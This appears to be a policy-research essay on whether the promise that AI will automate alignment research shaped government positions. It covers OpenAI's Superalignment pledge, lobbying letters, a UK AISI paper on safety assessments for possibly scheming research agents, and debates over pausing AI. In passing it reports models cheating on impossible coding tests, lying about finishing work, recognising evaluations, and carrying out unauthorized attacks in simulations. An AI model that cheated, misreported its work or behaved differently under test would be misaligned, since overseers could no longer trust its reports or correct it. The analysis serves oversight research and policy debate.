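OpenAI replied that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was upholding the commitment. The announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute, but specifically to aligning superintelligence. Safety work also includes things like stopping a chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions, so under OpenAI's later interpretation, it could keep the pledge without doing any automated alignment research.

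Ten days after Schatz's letter, Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Altman, questioning whether OpenAI could police itself. Grassley (2024) contrasted OpenAI's statement that it had created a Superalignment team with a press report in which employees said the company had skirted its safety procedures to launch its GPT-4o model.

These six senators had come to see the Superalignment team as a reason to doubt OpenAI's voluntary commitments. This is the opposite of the suspected effect, which is that promises to solve alignment reassure lawmakers, but it happened only because employees talked to journalists.

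### Later reports to governments

Days after the team's end, at the AI Seoul Summit, OpenAI backed new commitments under which companies would share information about how they reduce the risks of their models. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, it published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, an account of its progress on the commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. The update covers outside testing, security, the committees that review new models, and other projects, including a clean energy hackathon. It contains nothing about Superalignment, the 20% or the end of the team, and alignment appears only in a short description of the company's research teams. A passage on security links to the 2023 summit report, which describes the four-year goal.

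OpenAI may not have counted the 20% pledge among the commitments it had to account for in Paris. But in 2023 it had included the pledge, under the heading of priority research, in its report on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments.

Two months after Paris, OpenAI answered a question about how it advances research and investment in safety. The question is part of a voluntary G7 scheme in which AI developers publish reports on how they manage risk. OpenAI's answer, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), covers red teaming, the study of what happens inside models, bias, misuse, and grants to outside researchers. It does not mention the pledge or automated alignment.

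These omissions fit a change of approach. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, laid out a safety plan that, in Kahn's summary, put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark also talked about testing when they tried to reassure members of Congress. But a government that had taken the four-year goal seriously would not have learned from the Paris or G7 reports that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for it.

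### Asking the White House for lighter rules

OpenAI had an opportunity to use the promise in early 2025, when the White House invited proposals for its AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wanted the federal government to work with AI companies on "a purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that took part would be protected from state laws on the security of the most advanced models. His example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that aimed to prevent AI catastrophes.

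Lehane (2025) said that states had introduced 781 AI bills that year and argued that complying with a patchwork of laws would slow American companies. Chinese companies would gain, he argued, because states would find it harder to enforce their laws against them. He told the White House that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how narrow the American lead was.

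Lehane also wrote that AGI was approaching and that AI models were taking less and less time to improve. He did not say that AI would work out how to control such systems, or that regulation would delay the AI that could, though either claim would have fit there.

In October 2025 Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House science office again, mostly about electricity, and called for the country to build 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. He again asked for protection from state laws, this time for companies that work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and argued that "federal regulations should not outpace consensus-based standards". Clark had told House members much the same thing that June.

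One of Lehane's October arguments is a little closer to the promise. He presented lighter regulation as good for safety, writing that existing rules could obstruct safety work, for example if companies had to wait for export licenses before specialists could test a model's knowledge of chemical weapons. But people would do this testing, and they would do it on existing models.

Lehane may have left the promise out because of his audience. He opened his March letter with President Trump's statement that it was American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. An argument about China suited that policy better than one that starts by admitting that nobody can control superintelligence.

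Google also asked the White House to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules" on advanced AI, according to TechTarget, which counted more than 8,700 submissions to the Action Plan. Someone may have used the promise in a submission not discussed here. These letters also don't show what companies may have told other bodies, such as the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, or the House of Lords inquiry into large language models.

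### Anthropic and the risks of automated research

In its response to the same White House consultation, Anthropic (2025) expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, perhaps by late 2026 or 2027, and compared it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system could presumably do alignment research, but Anthropic instead used the forecast to argue that the government needed its own experts and secure computers to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. It thought the law should require developers to run such tests if the evidence showed critical risks to national security. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports. When the administration published its plan, Anthropic repeated that request and asked for transparency standards for AI development.

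By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wanted more regulation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which independent testers would have to examine powerful models and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. The testers would look for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research and development, which could accelerate the other three. Automated research and development is also supposed to solve alignment, but Amodei asked lawmakers to treat it as a hazard and did not claim that it would do so.

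Amodei does expect AI to do a great deal of science, and he uses this to argue for lighter rules in other fields. In medicine, he suggests that AI predictions could replace some animal tests, that better drugs would need smaller trials, and that regulators should prepare to approve good drugs faster. But he limits his point to what people do with AI, "in contrast to AI itself", so it does not extend to the argument that regulators can relax because AI will soon make AI safe.

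Amodei also explains why Anthropic asked governments for less in earlier years. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company could not tell exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. It worried that laws written then would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so in 2025 it supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. Helen Toner had told senators in 2024 that companies were making this kind of argument. Amodei has an interest in making his company's past decisions look sensible, but his stated reason for weaker rules is that people knew too little about the risks. He doesn't say that he expected AI to remove those risks.

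### Automated alignment and a request for rules

OpenAI brought automated alignment back into its policy work on September 9, 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company aimed to build "automated AI researchers that work under human supervision". They would work on both alignment and capabilities, and each generation would help make the next one safer and easier to control. He wrote that AI was not yet improving itself without people, and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". If developers couldn't meet safety standards without slowing down, he wanted them to slow down.

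Lehane combined this conditional form of the promise with a request for binding rules. He asked Congress to act before it adjourned, and to require common tests, independent assessments and reports of serious incidents. He also wanted governments to agree on how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. Eighteen months earlier, he had asked the White House to protect companies from state laws on advanced AI. Now he wanted states to keep passing laws until Congress acted, and he endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had not supported before. He gave the recent jump in AI capabilities as the reason.

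Lehane did want the rules limited to a handful of well-funded laboratories, and he wrote that they should not become a way to restrict models that anyone can download. His statement still isn't an argument for lighter rules, though a company that asks for regulation may hope to shape it. Calling for mandatory tests and a way to stop development would be a strange way to persuade Congress that the problem would solve itself.

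Lehane was much vaguer about alignment research than OpenAI had been in 2023. He did not give a deadline, say how much compute the company would devote to it, or explain what human supervision would involve once AI systems doing research produce more work than people can read. The 2023 pledge was ambiguous, but it included a number, so Schatz and his colleagues could ask whether OpenAI was keeping its word. They would have much less to ask about in Lehane's statement.

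In 2023, OpenAI gave governments its four-year goal without the caveats, and in 2026 it gave them a conditional version of the promise. It did not, in either document, claim that AI was sure to solve alignment or ask for lighter rules. It did ask for lighter rules in 2025, but did not use automated alignment to support those requests. An official who remembered the four-year goal might still have found the requests easier to accept.

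## Have governments adopted the promise in their own documents?

Governments have started to write about AI doing safety work, usually as a technique to test or a risk to manage. When UK ministers announced money for alignment research in February 2026, they did not suggest that AI would do the research. Three months later, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argued that automated alignment could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous system was safe.

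The documents below come from the UK and two international expert groups. They don't show what the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI assumes about automated alignment.

### Two international reports

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a conference to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from government bodies in the UK, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea, and from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Its summary for policymakers covers seven areas, one of which is loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development.

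Casper and colleagues write that developers already use AI to automate major parts of safety and oversight inside their companies. This is the closest the summary comes to automated alignment, and they list it as a problem. They warn that if AI does the overseeing, people "may struggle to understand and verify the system of oversight itself". They want research on how to tell whether an AI supervisor is trustworthy and how to measure the automation of AI research. They also want outside authorities to have a secure way to learn when a company's internal systems pass a regulatory threshold.

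They do include one use of AI among the promising directions. Developers could use AI with no goals of its own as a guardrail for AI agents, which do pursue goals. People would design this safety tool, and it would not do alignment research.

The conference participants had a recent reason to worry about whether people can check a model's alignment. Apollo Research had tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model's output often mentioned that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that its results could not be reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. A model that recognizes tests is a problem for automated alignment, which starts with people confirming that the first generation of AI systems doing the research is trustworthy.

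Casper and colleagues also argue that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability, in addition to better research, because methods that already exist could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A government that took this advice would need to act now, even if it expected AI to make great progress on alignment later. But the advice is not binding. Casper and colleagues call their work a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and the officials who took part did not commit their governments to anything.

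The International AI Safety Report has more formal government backing. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its advisory panel has representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. Its *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reviews methods for making AI safer. It discusses AI assistance as part of the usual training method, in which people rate a model's answers. The ratings can be inconsistent or systematically wrong, so researchers have given the raters, and sometimes AI models themselves, better tools for finding errors. This is a modest research option, since the tools help people do a job they already do. Bengio and colleagues also note that the effectiveness of improved training methods varies with the setting.

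The update does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it. The main report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026. It has no separate section on automated alignment, although its sections on loss of control and technical safeguards would be natural places to discuss the topic.

### What UK ministers have said

The UK government has talked about alignment more than most governments, because it runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. At the launch in July 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the project would help protect the British public from the most serious risks of AI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also quotes Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, who said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development".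 Irving was very familiar with the argument that AI will close this gap, but he did not make it in the quote.

When the fund grew in February 2026, ministers were more upbeat. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said the country had "built strong safety foundations". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to the use of AI and said alignment research "tackles this head-on". The announcement also warns that without more progress on alignment, powerful models could act in ways that are hard to anticipate or control.

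Ministers offered reassurance by saying that the government was paying researchers to work on the problem, which is different from promising that AI will solve it. A voter or a member of Parliament might relax after hearing this too, perhaps with as little justification, since a grant program doesn't guarantee a solution. But these statements aren't evidence that ministers believed AI would find one.

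*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains that the UK government had also encouraged AI developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI's report for the summit repeated the four-year goal it had announced in July 2023. The government wanted to make companies' practices more transparent, and inviting a company to publish its plan doesn't amount to endorsing it.

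| Document | How it treats AI-assisted safety work | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, November 2025 | Research option | Tools that help people and models find errors during training |
| UK government, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Grants for researchers working on alignment |
| Bowkis and colleagues, May 2026 | Possible solution with a serious hazard | AI agents taking over alignment research |
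| Casper and colleagues, July 2026 | Mainly a hazard, partly a research option | AI that oversees other AI inside companies |

### The plan that AISI researchers examined

The UK's AISI is best known for testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but it has followed the automation of research since at least 2024, when it paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about when their own work might be automated. In April 2026, it published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and the next month it published a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee.

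The paper by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Irving examines the typical three-step plan for automated alignment, in which developers confirm that their first research agents are not scheming, use each generation to study the next, and finally put the agents in charge of the research.

"Scheming" here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This definition is fairly narrow, so an agent that sometimes cheats on a test to get a better score might not count as scheming if it had no hidden long-term aim.

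They number the generations, so that Agent 0 helps people study Agent 1, Agent 1 helps them study Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. At each step, the research has to end in what they call an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

or the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, given everything the researchers have found. The estimate has to show that the risk is low, and it has to be calibrated, meaning that if developers make many assessments that put the risk at 1%, about one in a hundred of those agents should turn out to be scheming. A well-founded estimate of 30% would be calibrated but would not justify releasing the agent. An estimate of 0.1% would be no use if the researchers had badly misjudged their evidence.

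If Agent N+1 will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent. A mistake in one generation can therefore affect all later ones.

The plan could fail in several ways. Agent 0 might be scheming and sabotage the work. People and agents might also fail to find a way to align the next agent, but they would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set these two cases aside and study a third, in which the agents are not scheming and the research looks good, but the assessment is wrong. This case is the most troubling for a government because a regulator who received the assessment would see a low risk estimate and a large body of supporting research, just as if the plan had worked.

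### Why some of the research is hard to check

Some research tasks have clear standards of success, so experts can agree on, for example, whether a proof is valid or an experiment's code runs. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks crisp and the rest fuzzy. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. People can recognize a picture of a bus even though they can't write down exactly what makes it one. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

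Alignment research has many of these because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. Instead they test it for honesty, look for warning signs in its internal workings, or experiment on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system, and experts may disagree. Research on making AI more capable has less of this problem, because benchmarks can score the results.

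Combining the evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming. How much the papers show together depends heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that people start out thinking the agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the ten papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, a risk of about 0.1%.

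Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The risk is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

or about 50 times higher, even if the researchers carried out every experiment correctly. In practice, they may not know which assumptions the papers share, or how likely those assumptions are to fail.

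Human scientists make errors of judgment like these too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep testing the theory safely. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get that chance, since they might not discover that an assessment was too optimistic until someone had deployed the agent.

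Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers avoided most of these difficulties. In the April 2026 experiment, the agents tried to raise a score that people had defined. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually invent their own measures of progress, and a flaw in such a measure would then affect all the research that relied on it.

### Why errors by AI could be harder to spot

Errors are not a special weakness of AI, so the argument depends on whether people would be worse at catching errors in AI research than in their own. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think so:

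- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so give away the test to the model that is taking it.
- Copies of an agent have the same training and the same internal parameters, so they're likely to share blind spots.
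- Agents produce so much research that an assessment could draw on far more evidence than people have ever had to combine. Reviewers may also feel pressure to hurry.
- An argument that a superintelligence is safe might depend on concepts that people can't understand, in which case they couldn't find an error in it.

Shared blind spots also make it less useful for developers to have AI check the research. A second agent would help most if it made different mistakes from the first, but agents with similar training often make the same ones.

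Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence that current models already mislead people about their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But they concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They worry about what will happen as the tasks get harder, but they have no experiment that shows reviewers approving a false safety assessment, and they don't estimate how likely that is. The paper is a good reason not to assume that automated alignment will work, but it doesn't show that automated alignment will fail.

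### Two possible remedies

One way to get reliable research from agents is to train them on tasks people can grade, and hope the skill carries over to tasks people can't. Suppose developers want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they already know those results.

If the existing tests measure honesty poorly, though, the agent may only learn to predict the results of those tests. And to check whether the skill has carried over, someone has to judge the agent's experiments, which was the original difficulty. Developers could avoid this if they had a theory of how models generalize that was good enough to predict whether the skill would carry over.

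The other remedy, which researchers call scalable oversight, is to make the hard tasks easier to judge. Irving helped develop one version, called debate, in 2018. Two AI agents argue about a claim until they reach a single point that a person can decide. The person might then judge a long and complicated piece of research without following all of it.

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, see two problems with using such methods for safety assessments. Some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgment, such as how much people can learn about a new agent from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. The methods also assume that people can easily combine the answers, as they can with the steps of a proof, but the answers in a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, as in the example of the ten papers.

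Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to make progress on both problems. Researchers could test whether a method helps people judge answers to problems outside their expertise, with experts marking the results. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. They write that if these problems can be solved, automated alignment would be more likely to produce solutions that people can trust. This is the conditional form of the promise, with the conditions set out in unusual detail. They add that efforts to train agents on the hard-to-judge tasks have so far made minimal progress.

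### What a staff paper says about government policy

The paper shows that people inside the UK government knew the companies' plan in detail and had serious doubts about it, but it does not show what ministers thought. Bowkis and colleagues published it on AISI's research page under their own names, and it does not commit the government to anything. If ministers had announced a policy based on the paper, that would be evidence of its influence, but they could equally have ignored it.

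AISI's research can affect policy. The UK government has said it will use the findings of another AISI publication, a report on trends in advanced AI, to inform policy decisions. That leaves ministers free to weigh the findings against other considerations, such as AI's economic benefits.

The researchers were also in close contact with the people whose plan they were criticizing. They thank Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, along with Daniel Kokotajlo, for reviewing the paper. The AISI researchers therefore had a good understanding of the arguments on both sides, unlike a senator who hears one confident sentence about the promise in a meeting.

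Irving and Pfau announced in June 2026 that they were starting the nonprofit Resolution with others from AISI and the research group Timaeus. They plan to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to invest heavily in automated research. They argue that AI that can match people at everything can by definition do alignment research, but that it may become misaligned first. They are also "not confident that automation will work in time", even with agents that aren't scheming.

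Two of the paper's four authors think automated alignment is worth a large bet, but that nobody should count on it. They want to use both mathematical theory and experiments, so that a false result has to pass two kinds of check. They decided against joining an AI company, partly because they might find that alignment is very difficult and would want to be able to say so loudly. In the process, the UK government lost its chief scientist for AI safety and some of the people who best understood the weaknesses of the companies' plan.

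### OpenAI's money in the Alignment Project

The same AISI team ran the Alignment Project, a fund partly financed by AI companies. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026 it had over £27 million, after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

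UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Most grants were between £50,000 and £1 million. One went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI under control. Another went to physicists at Stanford who want to make it easier to predict how a model will turn out after training. A third supports LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

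The fund is some evidence that the government was not relying on the promise. A government that expected AI to do the research would have less reason to pay mathematicians and economists to do it, although it might still want them to do preparatory work. UK AISI had said that it would open a second round of funding in the summer of 2026, but it later announced on its website for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year. It gave no reason there, but said it expected to offer other academic grants.

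The companies' money could have given them influence over which research the government supported. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (summer 2025), each funder "may review and score" applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. A company could have used this to favor projects that would help its own plan for automated alignment over projects that looked for flaws in it. AISI also told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that any restrictions on publishing their results would depend partly on who funded them, and mentioned commercial or sensitive information in venture-backed projects as a possible complication.

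These rules gave funders an opportunity, but they contain no sign that any company took it. The deadline for full applications was October 2025, four months before OpenAI and the government announced the grant. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund can support. OpenAI would be expected to say this, but its account fits the timetable.

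The selection process also had some protection against favoritism. AISI considered conflicts of interest from the first stage and kept staff who had helped applicants write their proposals off the assessment panel. These safeguards mattered for Bengio as well as the companies, because he advises the fund and his nonprofit received a grant. Recipients could not spend the money on lobbying.

AISI's later work is better evidence of its independence from funders than its rules are, because it includes work that a sponsor would not have chosen to publish. Its researchers published their criticism of automated alignment three months after OpenAI's grant became public, when Anthropic had been a funder for almost a year. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. AISI may still have held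 back other findings.

Money may also matter less to AISI than access. The institute advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and it describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. If a company stopped cooperating, AISI could find it harder to do its main job, whereas losing £5.6 million would mean fewer grants. A developer that wanted to pressure the institute would probably do better to threaten its access than its funding. The critical findings are some evidence against that kind of pressure too.

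Companies can gain from a grant without changing any decision. In the February announcement, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, appears alongside the deputy prime minister, which helps present the company as a responsible partner. *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), in the trade publication Capacity, reported that the pledges came "amid questions over digital sovereignty", that is, over how far a country depends on foreign technology companies.

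But even if the grant made ministers more sympathetic to OpenAI, the company used the occasion to present alignment as an open problem, not to tell the government that AI would solve it. Glaese said that the hardest problems needed independent teams testing different approaches. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more advanced systems, because "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable".

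## Has the promise been used to argue against pauses and binding rules?

A few people have used the promise to argue against a pause, mostly in essays for readers who already follow AI closely. The argument against slowing down that most clearly reached Washington was about China. In 2026, the leading developers began to describe automated alignment as one possible use of the extra time that slowing down would give them. No clear example is known of a company or official citing the promise to oppose a binding rule.

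### Four arguments for building stronger models

Opponents of slowing down AI development have argued that researchers need stronger models to study, that stronger models will do the alignment research, that society needs aligned AI to defend itself, and that rivals won't stop. Only the second argument is the promise that AI will solve alignment. The other three could be right even if AI never did any alignment research.

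In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Opponents of a pause replied with the argument about studying models, saying that alignment researchers would be stuck testing their ideas on GPT-4 or something weaker. They said engineers usually make a complex system work by building it, seeing how it fails and correcting it, and a pause would interrupt that cycle. They also argued that before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on, the theory they wrote turned out to be nearly useless.

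Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees with them about 2023 but not about the present. He writes that the question was always what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Since researchers now have models worth studying, the same argument has become a reason to slow down.

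Aschenbrenner both believed the promise and opposed a pause, but he did not connect the two in *Situational Awareness*. The opponents of the 2023 letter did, in a roundabout way. They argued that if AI improves gradually, people can use well-tested systems from one generation to help align the next. A sudden jump would spoil this, because the new system would be far more capable than anything available to check it. They thought a pause could cause such a jump, since it would probably stop developers from training better models without stopping chip makers from improving their chips. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years, so over a ten-year pause it would grow by a factor of

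2^(10/2.5) = 16

and developers could start using all of it on the day the pause ended.

This argument does use the conditional form of the promise against a pause, but it holds only if the pause is long, doesn't cover chips and ends abruptly. For the six months that the open letter asked for, the same formula gives a 15% gain in computing power (2^(0.5/2.5) ≈ 1.15), which is unlikely to cause a jump that older AI systems can't help people manage.

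The defense argument is more common. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki considers it the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Amodei (2026), in his November follow-up essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, applies the argument directly to a pause. It cites a cyberattack on Taiwanese government websites that Chinese hackers carried out with the help of an AI model anyone can download. The writer argues that since such attacks are already common, no sane leader would give up advanced tools for stopping them.

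The same piece relies even more on the argument that rivals will not stop. Five countries officially had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have built them since, so the writer expects an AI treaty to fail too. This argument doesn't involve aligning AI, and the piece opposes a pause without mentioning the hope that AI will solve alignment.

In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that even substantially slowing AI was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and nobody could make them comply. By September he had changed his mind and wanted companies to slow down. He still opposes a full stop, and in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will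 bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

Amodei bases his belief that AI can be safe on what people do, rather than on the promise that AI will solve alignment. He writes that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's confidence might still reassure a lawmaker, but that would have little to do with automated alignment.

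| Argument | Who has made it | Whether it reached policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers need stronger models to study | Opponents of the 2023 letter; Pachocki; Amodei, who now uses it in favor of slowing down | Published essays, but no known testimony against a pause |
| Stronger models will do the alignment research | Aschenbrenner; opponents of the 2023 letter, as part of a longer argument | OpenAI's report for the 2023 UK summit and its September 2026 policy statement, neither of which opposed a pause |
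| Society needs aligned AI for defense | Pachocki; Amodei; the Washington Free Beacon | Bengio told senators in 2023, while asking them to regulate |
| Rivals will not stop | Aschenbrenner; Amodei; the Washington Free Beacon | OpenAI's 2025 letter to the White House, which used it to ask for lighter rules |

The rivalry with China is the only one of these arguments that a company is known to have used to seek weaker regulation from a government. Lawmakers also make this argument themselves. OpenAI made no such request when it described automated alignment, and it called for mandatory rules alongside its 2026 description.

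### When a pause would help most

Believing the promise that AI will solve alignment doesn't clearly give a senator reason to oppose a pause. A six-month pause would delay the automated researchers by about six months, but it would also delay the dangerous systems and give human researchers six more months to work. Pausing now would hurt alignment only if it used up something scarce, so that developers couldn't pause again later, when AI could do more with the time.

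The usual candidate is a lead over competitors. In *Against SURA*, published in October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a plan for a world in which nobody manages to arrange a global pause. He imagines that the leading companies take alignment seriously and are some months ahead of a company that doesn't. They agree to stop for as long as their lead lasts, and they wait until the last moment to do it, which he calls "burning the lead". By then, they would have AI systems on the brink of superintelligence to help with the alignment research. Aschenbrenner similarly hoped the United States would have enough of a lead over China to use part of it for safety.

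Alexander calls this "a dangerous plan" and would much prefer a decades-long global pause. He defends it as a backup and disagrees with people who think a responsible company should stop now, whatever its competitors do.

An example with made-up numbers shows what the choice depends on. Let one unit be the alignment research that people can do in a month today, and suppose that developers can pause only once, for six months.

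| When developers pause | What AI adds | Useful research |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Nothing | 6 × 1 = 6 units |
| Later | Multiplies output by 10 | 6 × 10 = 60 units |
| Later | Multiplies output by 10, but people can check only twice today's output | 6 × 2 = 12 units |
| Never, because danger arrives before AI can help | Nothing | 0 units |

If everything goes well, waiting yields ten times as much research. If people can check only twice as much research as they do today, waiting yields only twice as much, because developers can't safely rely on research no one has checked. If a dangerous system arrives first, developers who waited gain nothing and miss the six units of research they could have had.

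Let q be the chance that AI becomes this helpful, and that developers do manage to pause, before the danger arrives. Waiting is then worth 60q units on average, or 12q if checking is the limit. It beats pausing today when

60q > 6, or q > 10%

without the limit on checking, and when

12q > 6, or q > 50%

with it. Someone who is fairly pessimistic about the timing could still choose to wait if people could check everything. With the limit, it takes better than even odds. This calculation also treats all units as equally useful. Twelve units of research on a system that is nearly superintelligent might be worth more than 60 on a chatbot, and the pause would also begin when mistakes were more dangerous.

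Developers already have some experience with the limit on checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by its model Claude. Reviewing the code then became the bottleneck. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a computing rule that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a tenth of the work still takes as long as before, automating the rest can't make the whole more than ten times faster.

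AI can do some of the checking too. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. It could make that estimate only because people had already traced those incidents to specific bugs, and nobody has a similar list of mistakes in alignment research on systems that don't exist yet.

The lead may also be much shorter than six months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use. In the example, one month yields ten units with the full benefit of AI, but only two if checking limits progress, which is less than a six-month pause today would yield.

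Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, rejects the late pause for a related reason. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. No company or country has a lead that long. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal.

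These disagreements are about when to pause and for how long. Even the case for waiting depends on developers stopping later, which they may not be able to do on their own. They would need tests that show when to stop and a way to confirm that their competitors have stopped too. Anthropic points out that the world has verification systems for arms treaties, but that they and the trust behind them took decades to build. A government that wants the option of a pause in two years would have to start preparing now.

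A lawmaker who accepts the promise therefore has a reason to vote against a pause that starts tomorrow, and a reason to vote for a law that lets the government order one later. The promise justifies opposing both only in a version that hardly anyone defends in public, in which AI solves alignment in time without anybody slowing down. Another objection to such a law is that a government might order a pause too early, or prolong it for political reasons long after researchers needed it, as some opponents in 2023 feared. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by specifying in the law what would start and end a pause.

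### Asking for time so that AI can help

In *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark think it would be good if the world could slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause too if other leading developers did so in a way everyone could verify.

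Favaro and Clark also consider what happens if AI systems start building their successors without people. Whether and how alignment would then be solved is one of the things they are least certain about. The models might be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people haven't. They might also be wise enough to stop if they couldn't find any. Or small faults in today's models could grow with each generation until people lose control. The first possibility is the promise that AI will solve alignment, and Anthropic presented it as one of several outcomes in an essay where it asked for the ability to stop.

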